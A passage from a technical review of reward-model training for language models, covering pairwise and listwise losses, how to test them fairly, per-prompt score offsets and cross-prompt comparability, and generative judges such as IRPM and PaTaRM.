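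That comparison changes the number of labels, the context and the model at once. Each six-text query ranks the new text against five texts with known scores, so three queries compare it with 15 texts, whereas three pairwise queries compare it with only three. The paper calls the comparison budgets equal but doesn't define a comparison. If a comparison means one query, the extra labels could explain the whole advantage. The reference may also favour long lists, since it comes from even longer ones. A better test of the model would split the same six-text rankings into pairs and fit Bradley–Terry to those.

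The experiment also estimates a separate number for each text and doesn't train a scorer, so it has little bearing on the choice of training loss. The result is useful for measuring a text with few calls to a judge.

### Evidence from language models

LiPO, a 2024 paper by Liu, Qin and colleagues, is an early and prominent case for listwise losses in language-model training. In its experiments, LambdaLoss outperformed DPO and other pairwise methods. But LiPO trained the language model directly, so its results apply to reward models only by analogy. LambdaLoss also used numerical labels, while ordinary DPO uses only which response was preferred, so some of the improvement could come from the richer labels.

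In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) train image generators on all the images for a prompt at once. They score each image with an existing reward model, convert the scores to shares with a softmax, and subtract the average share to give each image a positive or negative weight. The method beat pairwise baselines on two versions of Stable Diffusion. But it also used the size of the score differences, which binary preference labels leave out, so the gain can't be credited to the listwise form alone.

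Researchers at Berkeley released Starling, a language reward model, in 2023. They trained it with the listwise Plackett–Luce loss on GPT-4's rankings of seven responses to each prompt. Starling shows that listwise training is practical for a full-sized language reward model, but not that it works better than pairwise training.

### How to run a fair test

A developer with a few thousand human rankings could settle most of this. The test needs three separate comparisons, each changing one thing:

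| Effect | First scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Plackett–Luce on full rankings | Pairwise loss on all pairs from the same rankings |
| Number of labels | Pairwise loss on all pairs from each ranking | Pairwise loss on one random pair from each ranking |
| Context | Pairwise loss on pairs taken from rankings | Pairwise loss on the same pairs, judged alone |

For the loss comparison, the pairwise and listwise scorers should start from the same language model and train on the same prompts, responses and rankings in the same order. Each prompt should be one batch element, as described in "Putting comparisons into training batches", so that both scorers receive the same number of updates.

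The labels should come from people, or from an AI judge that reads the responses, because a gold scorer with added Plackett–Luce noise would make the listwise model's assumptions true by construction. The rankings should also include some near-duplicates, because the two losses should differ most on those.

Training both scorers for the same number of updates isn't quite enough for a fair comparison. The two losses produce gradients of different sizes, so each needs its own learning-rate search, with the same number of attempts on a separate set of prompts. The experimenter should also test both scorers at several points in training, because LiRE's result reversed between 300 and 5,000 epochs.

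Every condition needs several seeds, with the same seeds used for each loss. The number of seeds depends on how much the results vary. In the robot-arm study, the differences between matched runs had a standard deviation of 36 points, so reliably detecting a true difference of 10 points would take about 100 matched pairs of runs. Reward models should vary far less when the outcome is accuracy on fixed test pairs, and five to ten seeds may be enough to check this.

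The test set probably has to be large, because the expected effect is small. If the Plackett–Luce model is right, using the full likelihood on rankings of nine responses is equivalent to having about 14% more rankings. If doubling the data raises accuracy by three percentage points, 14% more data raises it by about half a point. If the two reward models disagree on a tenth of the test pairs, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 26,000 pairs, each from a different prompt. With a smaller test set, the experimenter could still rule out a difference large enough to matter in practice.

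Experiments should report within-prompt accuracy and best-of-n selection separately. Accuracy counts every pair, including pairs of poor responses, while best-of-n depends on the few responses at the top. The Plackett–Luce loss has its largest gradient on the score of the worst response in a ranking, so it could improve accuracy without improving best-of-n selection. The test pairs for accuracy should include some that judges saw alone and some from rankings, since a scorer may do better on the format it was trained on. For best-of-n, each scorer should choose from the same 16 or 64 new responses per prompt, and new judges should compare the choices without knowing which scorer made them. Prompts where both scorers choose the same response count as ties, and the experimenter should report how many there were.

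## What scores mean between prompts

Neither the pairwise nor the listwise losses determine the prompt offset, a constant c(x) added to all the scores under one prompt. The proof takes two lines. Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then for any two responses to x,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x)
= r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

So r and r′ give the same result for anything that depends only on score gaps between responses to the same prompt, including the Bradley–Terry loss, within-prompt accuracy and the winner of best-of-n selection. The gap between responses to two different prompts changes by c(x₁) − c(x₂), which can be any number.

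Suppose prompt A has two responses that people rated 4 and 3, and prompt B has two that they rated 2 and 1. A developer wants to keep the best two of the four. The table gives the scores from three possible scorers:

| Response | Rating | First scorer | Second scorer | Third scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A, worse | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, better | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B, worse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
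| Mean rating of the top two | | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

All three scorers order both same-prompt pairs correctly with a gap of 1, so each has a loss of 0.313 per pair. The first keeps one response from each prompt, for a mean rating of 3, while the highest possible mean is 3.5. The third keeps both of B's responses and does worse than random choice, which would average 2.5. Collecting more same-prompt comparisons wouldn't help the developer tell these scorers apart.

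### Which uses cancel the offset

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) lists how the offset affects several common uses of a scorer. The table below adds a few more.

| Use | Effect of adding c(x) |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | None |
| GRPO's subtraction of the group mean | Cancels |
| Comparing two language models' average scores on the same prompts | Cancels |
| Comparing their average scores on different prompts | Can change which model looks better |
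| Reinforcement learning with a baseline common to all prompts | Same update on average, but more noise |
| Accepting every response above a fixed threshold | Changes which responses pass |
| Pooled selection | Changes which responses stay |
| Taking the lowest score from several scorers | Can change even the choice between responses to one prompt |

In GRPO, adding an offset of 5 to scores of 1 and 0 gives 6 and 5. The group mean rises from 0.5 to 5.5, so subtracting it still leaves 0.5 and −0.5. A fixed threshold does not cancel offsets. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 on the first scorer accepts the response rated 2 and rejects the one rated 3.

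When all prompts share one baseline, adding an offset to one prompt's scores leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates much noisier. Suppose a language model is equally likely to give either of two responses, which score 1 and 0, and the baseline is 0.5. Sampling the better response makes it more likely, and sampling the worse one makes that less likely, so either sample shifts the log odds towards the better response by 0.25 times the learning rate. If an offset of 5 raises the scores to 6 and 5 while the baseline stays at 0.5, training reinforces whichever response the model samples. The shift, again in multiples of the learning rate, is 2.75 after the better response and −2.25 after the worse one. The average is still 0.25, but the individual updates are about ten times as large, and half of them move towards the worse response. PPO, the algorithm that trained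 InstructGPT, reduces this noise with a second network that predicts the score from the prompt and the text so far, so it can learn much of the offset.

When a developer combines several scorers, their offsets can affect which response wins on a single prompt. Suppose one scorer gives two responses 2 and 0, and another gives them 1 and 2. A cautious developer who uses the lower score for each response would prefer the first, by 1 to 0. If the second scorer's offset falls by 5, its scores become −4 and −3 and the second response wins, although neither scorer has changed its ordering. Averaging the two scorers would avoid this, because a change in either offset shifts both responses' averages by the same amount.

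### How arbitrary the offset is in practice

The loss leaves each prompt's offset free, but training still produces one. If these offsets were random, nobody could predict a prompt's average score from the prompt alone. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models, and averaged the scores that OpenAssistant's reward model gave each language model's responses to each prompt. Using half the prompts, they fitted a linear predictor of these averages from a numerical representation of the prompt. On the other half, it explained 46–59% of the variance in average scores, depending on the language model. Some of that came from differences between coding and chat prompts, but the predictor still explained 19–34% of the variance within the mathematics prompts.

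Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two reasons, both of which they call speculation. Preference datasets usually have many prompts with few responses each, which may push the network towards one scale for all prompts because that generalizes more easily. Some responses, such as refusals, may also lose under nearly every prompt, which would give different prompts something in common.

Reward model scores contain real information about which prompts got good answers, although a prompt's offset can be wrong even when it is predictable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared scores with human ratings from HelpSteer, where annotators rated the helpfulness of four responses per prompt from 0 to 4. Across prompts, the mean scores from six open reward models correlated with the mean ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When the scores and ratings came from different responses to the same prompts, the correlation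 was 0.22 to 0.31. That is fairly good, because the mean ratings of the two sets of responses correlated with each other at only 0.38.

Reward models' scores also vary between prompts in ways that people's ratings don't. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34–64% of the variance in the six models' scores and almost none of the variance in the ratings. All seventeen reward models and judges in one comparison gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings hardly differed. Filtering that data by score would keep too few responses to long prompts.

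### Fitting ratings or their differences

When a dataset has ratings, the developer can fit each score to its rating, or fit each same-prompt score gap to the difference between two ratings. The first approach teaches the scorer how prompts compare. The second ignores that information, which sounds wasteful but can produce a better scorer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse the choice with the model

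r(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x),

where r is the true rating without noise, f is a part that the scorer is able to learn, and b(x) is any effect of the prompt alone. The scorer may be unable to represent b(x).

Training a scorer to fit an effect that it can't represent can distort the other effects it learns. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with ratings around 4, and half are hard, with ratings around 2. Bullet points make no difference to quality, but they appear in 80% of the responses to easy prompts and 20% of the responses to hard ones. Bulleted responses then have an average rating of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, and plain ones 2.4. A scorer that can detect bullets but not difficulty will learn a 1.2-point bonus for bullets if it fits ratings. It will learn no bonus if it fits differences between responses to the same prompt, because bullets don't affect those differences. A language model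 can judge a prompt's difficulty to some extent, so the error should be smaller in practice.

Lee and colleagues bound the scorer's squared error after removing each prompt's average, for a finite set of candidate scorers. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the bounds are

ratings: ε + (F² + F·R)/N_x + σ²/N,
differences: F²/N_x + (σ² + F·R)/N.

Here N_x is the number of prompts, N is the total number of ratings, F is the largest score that a candidate can give, R is the largest rating and σ² is the noise in the ratings. The important term is ε, the average squared error of the best candidate when it has to match b(x) as well as f. More data doesn't reduce ε, but fitting differences removes it.

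Fitting differences can have higher variance, though. Suppose citing a source improves a response, but the responses to a given prompt nearly always all cite sources or all don't. Differences then provide evidence of a citation's value only on the rare mixed prompts, while ratings also provide it through comparisons between prompts. For scorers that are weighted sums of features, Lee and colleagues show that which method is better depends on how much the important features vary within prompts.

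Their simulation varies both influences. It has 200 prompts with eight responses each, and the feature that determines quality takes its less common value in only 2% of responses. It measures regret, which is how far the chosen response falls short of the best one available. When b(x) was zero, fitting ratings gave lower regret, but only by 0.004. Fitting differences gave lower regret by 0.019 when b(x) was typically half the size of f, and by 0.249 when it was twice the size. Fitting differences did much worse only when no prompt had responses with both values of the feature, where fitting ratings gave lower regret by 0.57 to 0.84 at every size of b(x).

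The test on language-model responses used 1,000 prompts, with 1,000 responses to each from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Three existing reward models were each used in turn as the gold scorer. Lee and colleagues trained linear scorers on the language model's fixed representations of responses to 800 prompts, labelling between 2 and 512 responses per prompt. They then used each scorer to pick one of the 1,000 responses to each of the other 200 prompts. With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, fitting differences gave significantly lower regret for all three gold scorers. With 512, regret was lower by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

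Labelling 64 responses to each of 800 prompts takes 51,200 ratings, which is practical for an automatic judge but seldom for people. The scorers were linear models on fixed features, so they may have represented b(x) less accurately than a fully retrained network would. Two of the gold scorers had learned from pairs, which does not constrain their offsets, so this test favours differences. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 24.0% reduction came with the third gold scorer, ArmoRM, which learned from ratings.

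A developer can use held-out data to choose how much weight to give each loss. In the simulation, Lee and colleagues mixed the two losses in varying proportions and chose the mixture that best predicted rating differences on held-out prompts. This mixture performed about as well as the better of the two methods, except when the data had no mixed prompts, so the held-out differences couldn't reveal the problem. Holding out whole prompts is essential, and so is validating on differences, because validating on the ratings themselves would reward a scorer for fitting b(x).

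### When the prompt's mean is part of the answer

All of that assumes that the scorer will choose between responses to one prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski study pooled selection, where b(x) may be what the developer wants to know. Let e_j be the error in the score of response j, meaning its score minus its rating, and let ē be the average error over the n responses to a prompt. The ordinary squared loss on the ratings then splits exactly into two parts:

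(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē².

The first part measures errors in the score gaps between responses to the same prompt. The second is the squared difference between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating. In the example with prompts A and B, the first scorer is too low by 3 on both of A's responses and by 1 on both of B's. The first part is therefore zero for both prompts, and the whole loss, 9 for A and 1 for B, comes from the second.

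Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained scorers with three versions of this loss. One used the correct mean ratings, one shuffled the means so that each prompt had the mean of another, and one left out the second part altogether. The shuffled version is a useful control because it also has a target for the mean, just the wrong one. They started from Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, using five random seeds per version. Each scorer then kept the top 30% of 4,492 responses to 1,123 new prompts:

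| Target for the prompt's mean score | Within-prompt accuracy, 0.6B | Mean rating of kept responses, 0.6B | Within-prompt accuracy, 1.7B | Mean rating of kept responses, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mean | 73.4% | 3.297 | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Another prompt's mean | 73.7% | 3.175 | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| None | 74.2% | 3.202 | 76.1% | 3.226 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, training with the correct means raised the kept set's average rating by 0.118 points over training with no mean target (interval 0.072 to 0.160). The rating improved in every seed, even though within-prompt accuracy was 0.8 points lower. Random selection would have averaged 2.850 and perfect selection by the ratings 3.808, so the correct means raised the scorer's share of the possible improvement from 39% to 52%. The comparison slightly favours the correct means, because the other two versions reused settings tuned for the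 ordinary loss on ratings.

The same researchers also tested subtracting a prompt's mean from existing scores. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, they generated twelve reference responses and subtracted the average score of these from the scores of the four rated responses. The order within each prompt stayed the same, but the mean rating of the top-scoring 30% of responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the model with the largest drop, half of the selected responses changed, and the new ones had an average rating of 2.65, against 3.31 for those they replaced. The selected responses were also worse after the subtraction when two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, served as judges.

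Subtracting each prompt's mean score leaves a measure of how much better or worse a response is than the average response to that prompt. Suppose a scorer exactly matches the ratings, giving 4 and 3 to the responses to prompt A and 2 and 1 to the responses to prompt B. After subtraction, the scores for each prompt are 0.5 and −0.5, so it is no longer possible to tell from them that A's responses were better than B's.

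For these models, the order within prompts was a minor problem. Keeping each model's order but selecting the ideal number of responses from each prompt would have improved the selected set by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order as well would have added at most 0.055 points. These figures overstate what a real scorer could gain, because a single annotator rated each response and part of the ideal selection's gain comes from that annotator's errors. Still, they suggest that a developer who filters data across prompts would gain more from comparable scores than from a few more points of within-prompt accuracy.

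Subtracting the reference means has not been shown to improve a model trained on the selected data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of two datasets, one selected by raw scores and one by scores with the reference means subtracted. The datasets shared just under half of their responses. Both trained models won 50–51% of comparisons with the base model, and neither of two AI judges preferred one to the other. This was a weak test, because the judges changed their verdict on most of the prompts checked when the two answers swapped places. The test also didn't use the scorers trained with correct, shuffled and missing means, so nobody has measured whether the 0.118-point gain leads to better fine-tuned models.

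A high average rating may not be the right aim for training data. Pooled selection takes more responses from prompts that language models already answer well, so it may drop the hard prompts that a model could learn most from. To preserve the mix of prompts, a developer can keep the best response to each one, which doesn't require scores to be comparable between prompts. Another option is to set a quota for each topic and pool responses only within topics.

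### Why the two results are compatible

The two papers compare the same pair of losses. Leaving out the mean target is the same as fitting differences, because the average squared error in the differences between n ratings is 2n/(n − 1) times the within-prompt part of the split above. Lee and colleagues found that fitting differences gave better choices, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that it gave worse ones.

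The two studies measured different decisions. Regret in the first study depends only on which response the scorer picks for each prompt, and adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores can't change that. For this purpose b(x) is a nuisance, and any capacity the scorer uses to fit it can increase regret. The quality of a pooled selection depends on how many responses each prompt contributes, and deciding that requires b(x). In the second study, the 1.7B scorer without a mean target was the best of the three within prompts and the worst at pooled selection.

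The within-prompt results also agree with one another fairly well. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on HelpSteer2 pairs, with two responses per prompt, fitting ratings gave higher within-prompt accuracy than fitting differences (68.1% against 65.0%). Fitting differences did slightly better with four responses per prompt and, in the other study, clearly better with 64 or more. The bias–variance analysis predicts this pattern, since more responses per prompt reduce the variance of the difference method but not the bias of the rating method. However, the datasets and models also differed, so the pattern can't be attributed to the number of responses alone.

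A developer who needs both kinds of decision from one scorer could multiply the mean term by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 fits only differences, and a weight of 1 fits ratings. The developer would choose the weight by testing the scorer on held-out prompts, using the decision that matters most. The mixture that Lee and colleagues tested works similarly, but they evaluated it only on choices within prompts.

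### Supplying a common scale

Scores are comparable between prompts only if the training data contains some evidence about how prompts compare. Both cross-prompt judgements ("Comparing responses to the same prompt or to different prompts") and ratings can supply it. Two reward models from NVIDIA combine the Bradley–Terry loss with regression on ratings. A developer with a large set of pairs could try a cheaper version, rating one or two responses for some of the prompts and adding a mean term for those prompts alone. No one seems to have tested how few ratings would be enough.

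Ratings help compare responses between prompts only if raters apply one standard to every prompt, and even then the prompt's effect may be small. In HelpSteer2, two responses to the same prompt had ratings no more alike than those of responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski still got better results on that data when they used each pair's correct mean rating as a training target. The set selected from HelpSteer improved by 0.060 points over training with no mean target and by 0.180 over Bradley–Terry training. A pair's mean rating measures how good those two responses are, whether or not it reflects anything general about the prompt.

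In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) get an absolute scale without hiring raters. They use a language model to classify users' replies in chatbot conversations into four levels of satisfaction with the previous response, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). The scorer learns to predict the probabilities that a response's level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is 1 plus their sum, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Adding a constant to a prompt's scores would make these probabilities wrong, so the loss penalises offsets that the labels don't support. This method, called ordinal regression, doesn't assume that the four levels are evenly spaced, as plain regression does.

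To test whether scores are comparable between prompts, Peng and colleagues took 948 new responses with positive or negative feedback and measured how often a positive one scored higher than a negative one, regardless of their prompts. WildReward did much better than several reward models trained on pairs. But the test labels came from the same source and classification procedure as WildReward's training labels, which gave it an advantage unrelated to the loss. WildReward did not stand out in an independent check by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski on the HelpSteer pool. The 30% of responses it scored highest had a mean rating of 3.24, compared with 3.20 to 3.33 for the six main models in their study, three of which had learned only from pairs.

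Peng and colleagues also report that online DPO with WildReward raised a language model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. This result doesn't show whether scores are comparable between prompts either, because each training pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses to one prompt, so any offset specific to that prompt cancels.

User feedback can also introduce offsets between prompts. People who ask for something harmful are often annoyed by a correct refusal, so these prompts get low satisfaction labels whatever the quality of the response. WildReward corrected about 572 such labels among some 186,000 examples. The correction raised the share of test pairs in which the smaller WildReward model preferred the proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%.

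### Estimating a prompt's mean and removing it

For reinforcement learning, where differences between prompts mostly add noise, the developer may want to remove them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a second small layer to the reward model. It reads the network's state at the last word of the prompt, before the response begins, and outputs an estimate C(x) of the prompt's mean score. Training adds the following term to the Bradley–Terry loss:

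η · [(r(x, y_w) − C(x))² + (r(x, y_l) − C(x))²].

PPO then uses r(x, y) − C(x) as the reward. The extra layer takes almost no compute to run, and the method doesn't require generating reference responses.

They were concerned that a scorer trained on many kinds of writing task may give high scores to one format whatever the task. One example prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The ordinary reward model scored a technology article slightly above an advertisement, while the model trained with the extra term put the advertisement first. Subtracting C(x) can't have caused this, because C(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, so the change must come from the retraining. One possible reason is that the extra term also penalises large gaps. When C(x) is halfway between the two scores, the bracket equals half the squared gap. With Wang and colleagues' setting of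 η = 0.05, training on a single pair whose scores can vary freely would then stop at a gap of about 2.1.

The results are mixed. After PPO, a Llama 2 model trained with the method scored 31.6 on the reading benchmark DROP, up from 29.5 with the ordinary reward model. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU was level, and its score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench fell from 3.09 to 2.98. The reward model's accuracy on chat pairs dropped from 89.7% to 74.0%, which Wang and colleagues name as a limitation. A version that also corrected for response length scored 3.67 on MT-Bench and 88.2% on the chat pairs.

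Unsurprisingly, removing the offset has a modest effect on PPO. Lee and colleagues note that a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. PPO's value network also absorbs part of the noise. The corrected scores are a poor choice for filtering a dataset, because subtracting prompt means worsened pooled selection on HelpSteer.

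Expected reward prediction gives a similar estimate for a reward model that already exists. Its predicted mean includes the scorer's offset, so it can serve as a separate baseline for each prompt but can't show whether one prompt's responses are better than another's. Hasanaliyev and colleagues use it to decide which of several language models should answer a prompt. They fit one predictor per language model and send the prompt to the model with the highest predicted score, minus a penalty for the computation it uses. This beat sending every prompt in a category to the model with the best average there. The offset does no harm here, because the decision compares models on the same prompt. If the predictors use the same training prompts and settings, the offset cancels exactly, because fitting a linear predictor of this kind to the difference between two models' scores gives the same result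 as subtracting their separate predictions.

### Correcting scores after training

A developer who can't retrain a reward model can try to correct its scale with a small set of ratings, but this did not clearly improve selection when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it. They predicted each response's rating from the prompt's mean reference score and the response's distance from that mean, with a separate weight for each. They fitted the weights on half of the HelpSteer prompts and selected responses from the other half. The mean rating of the selected responses changed by between −0.011 and +0.018 points compared with raw scores. Raw scores are therefore a reasonable default for pooled selection with an existing reward model, even though the pairwise loss doesn't guarantee that they will work.

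Fixed thresholds need more care because the share of responses they keep can vary between datasets. Thresholds that kept 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26–35% of the responses to the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46–60% for five of the six reward models. Always keeping the top 30% avoids this variation, but it would keep bad responses if the whole pool were bad. To enforce a minimum quality, the developer should have people rate a sample of responses just above and below the proposed threshold, and repeat the check whenever the mix of prompts or the model writing the responses changes.

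## Grouping for scorers that write out a judgement

The scorers so far read a response and return a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique before giving a score or a choice. People can read the critique, and a developer can sample several critiques of one response and average their scores. But writing a critique takes much more computation than producing a single number, so the size of the comparison group affects how much computation the model needs as well as what it learns.

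### One response, two responses or the whole list

A judge can read one response at a time, two at a time, or every response to the prompt together.

| What the judge reads | Judgements for n responses | For eight responses | Does a response's score depend on its companions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | n | 8 | No, though it varies from critique to critique |
| Two responses, for every pair | n(n−1)/2 | 28 | Each verdict doesn't, but the number of wins does |
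| The whole list | 1 | 1 | It can |

A response that wins six of its seven comparisons in a weak group might win only one in a strong group. This does little harm in GRPO, which uses only differences within the group. But win counts cannot be compared with a fixed threshold or used to select from responses pooled across prompts, because six wins under one prompt may indicate a worse response than one win under another.

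Preference pairs are natural training data for a judge that reads two responses, since training can reward it for naming the preferred one. Two recent methods also use pairs, rather than ratings, which cost more to collect, to train a judge that reads one response at a time.

### Training a one-response judge on pairs

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, extend the Bradley–Terry model to a judge whose scores vary from one critique to the next. For each pair in the training data:

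1. The judge reads the chosen response alone and writes G critiques, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. It does the same for the rejected response.
2. The program compares every chosen score with every rejected score. A comparison is correct if the chosen score is higher.
3. Each critique's reward is its share of correct comparisons.
4. The program normalises the rewards within each group of G critiques and updates the judge, as in the original version of GRPO.

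With G = 3, six critiques give nine comparisons:

| Response | Score | Correct comparisons | Reward | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 8.0 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Chosen | 6.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Chosen | 5.0 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Rejected | 7.0 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Rejected | 6.0 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Rejected | 4.0 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1 |

Once every chosen score is above every rejected score, all the rewards equal 1 and normalising reduces them to zero. Training then no longer pushes the scores further apart, whereas the logistic loss would continue to do so.

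Song and colleagues also tried a graded reward, in which the reward for each comparison is σ(chosen score − rejected score) instead of 1 or 0, and training collapsed. Suppose the chosen scores are 9, 8 and 7 and the rejected ones are 3, 2 and 1. The chosen critiques then get average rewards of 0.999, 0.997 and 0.991. Normalising these nearly equal rewards gives 0.82, 0.29 and −1.11, so training keeps pushing the scores towards the ends of the scale.

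The main results use a simpler version, IRPM-Mean, which compares each score with the other group's mean. In the example, the rejected scores average 5.67, so the chosen scores of 8.0 and 6.5 get a reward of 1 and the score of 5.0 gets −1. This version did slightly better on average than using the share of correct comparisons as the reward, probably because a mean is less noisy than individual scores.

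Song and colleagues started with more than 40,000 human preferences from HelpSteer3 and removed very long inputs and pairs where one response was at most slightly better, leaving about 21,000. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, removing the weak preferences raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 70.7% to 72.9%. Accuracy rose to 74.0% when a score in a "much better" pair also had to clear the other group's mean by a full point.

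The most useful baselines are other 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same pairs. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style, and JudgeBench contains 350 difficult pairs:

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scorer | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| IRPM-Mean, reading one response | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Judge reading two responses | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

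Reading one response at a time therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on average. In a separate test with 8-billion-parameter judges trained on equal numbers of critiques, the judge that read two responses scored 0.9 to 1.9 points higher than the judge that read one.

The 8-billion-parameter IRPM judge's claimed average gain of 2.8 points is over TIR-Judge-Zero-8B, a one-response judge that can run code. IRPM scored 77.9 against 76.3 on RM-Bench, 70.0 against 67.5 on JudgeBench and 85.7 against 81.4 on RewardBench. On a fourth test, which asks judges to pick out correct answers, TIR-Judge-Zero scored higher, 70.3 to 68.7. Including that test would cut the average gain to 1.7 points.

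Across four benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 77.2, up from 73.8 before training. Averaging eight scores per response raised this to 81.4, close to the 81.8 of the best judge that reads two responses. Averaging helps partly because it breaks ties. The judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs with one critique per response, but in only 0.47% with eight.

Song and colleagues also measured the hours needed to train each judge and then use it in reinforcement learning, on the same hardware:

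| Scorer | Training the scorer | Reinforcement learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| IRPM | 82 | 47 | 129 |
| RM-R1, which reads two responses | 60 | 108 | 168 |

IRPM takes less time than RM-R1 but more than twice as long as a plain scorer. Its reward also doesn't fix the offset of each prompt's scores. However, the judge's instructions describe what each range of scores means, which may help with comparisons between prompts.

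### PaTaRM and criteria for each response

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) independently developed nearly the same reward in *PaTaRM*. Each critique gets a reward only if its score falls on the correct side of the other response's mean score. The reward is 1.2 for a gap of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a wider one.

Jian and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge with a constant reward of 1.3, and it collapsed late in training. They attribute the collapse to the judge exploiting tiny gaps. But IRPM-Mean also uses a constant reward, and it was among the most stable versions that Song and colleagues tested, so something else in Jian and colleagues' set-up may have caused the collapse.

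PaTaRM differs more in its criteria. IRPM's judge uses one fixed set of instructions, while PaTaRM's judge combines general criteria with ones it writes for each prompt and response. The tailored criteria suit unusual requests, but because they are written separately for each response, the judge may evaluate two responses to the same prompt by slightly different standards.

Jian and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry scorers on the same data as PaTaRM. At 8 billion parameters, the Bradley–Terry scorer did better on RewardBench (86.3 to 84.3), while PaTaRM did better on RM-Bench (78.7 to 70.3). Each scorer then picked the best of eight responses. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the responses, PaTaRM's choices beat a reference model's answers 20.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the Bradley–Terry scorer's choices and 14.2% for random ones. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, both scorers'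 choices won 59.9% of the time.

In another test, the experimenters flipped half of the preference labels at random. The Bradley–Terry scorer's accuracy fell to chance, while PaTaRM's dropped and then partly recovered. Labels flipped at this rate contain no information about which response is better, so PaTaRM's accuracy must come from what the judge knew before training. The result suggests that training on bad labels damages PaTaRM less than the Bradley–Terry scorer, but not that PaTaRM can learn from such labels.

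### Turning verdicts into scores

A judge that reads two responses doesn't directly give the scores that reinforcement learning needs. One shortcut compares each response with a reference and uses the probability that the judge assigns to the word naming the winner. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, point out that this often fails after a written critique. By then the judge has made up its mind, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. They count wins instead. The cost depends on which comparisons the program makes:

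| Method | Judgements for n responses | For eight responses | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | n(n−1)/2 | 28 | 0 to 7 wins each |
| Knockout tournament | n − 1 | 7 | A winner |
| Three opponents each | At most 3n | 24 | A fitted strength |
| One reference from the group | n − 1 | 7 | Better or worse than the reference |
| k fixed reference responses | kn | 64 if k = 8 | 0 to k wins each |

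**Knockout tournaments.** In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) pair responses at random, keep the winners and repeat until one is left. Each comparison eliminates one response, so n responses need only n − 1 comparisons. When their 32-billion-parameter judge chose among eight answers to each maths problem, accuracy was 90.0% with a knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings, a chess rating system that they normally base on comparisons of every pair.

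Maths may be an easy case for knockouts, because several of the eight answers are often correct and any of them will do. If a single response is best and the judge prefers it to any opponent 80% of the time, it wins all three rounds with probability 0.8³, or 51%. *Open Rubric System* (2026) mentions later work on seeded knockouts. Seeding usually keeps strong responses from meeting early, but it requires a rough ranking beforehand.

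A knockout gives poor rewards for reinforcement learning because half of the responses lose in the first round and are left tied. To produce rewards, Guo and colleagues instead matched each of eight responses with four random opponents and computed Elo ratings. This takes 32 comparisons, more than the 28 needed to compare every pair once. IRPM's claim to cut the judge's work to 25% uses 32 as the baseline, and with 28 the figure would be 29%.

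In *Reasoning Arena* (2026), each new response is compared with three that have already arrived, so the judge can start before the slowest response is finished. Raw win rates would be unfair because beating three weak opponents would count as much as beating three strong ones. The method therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results, which adjusts for the opponents' strength.

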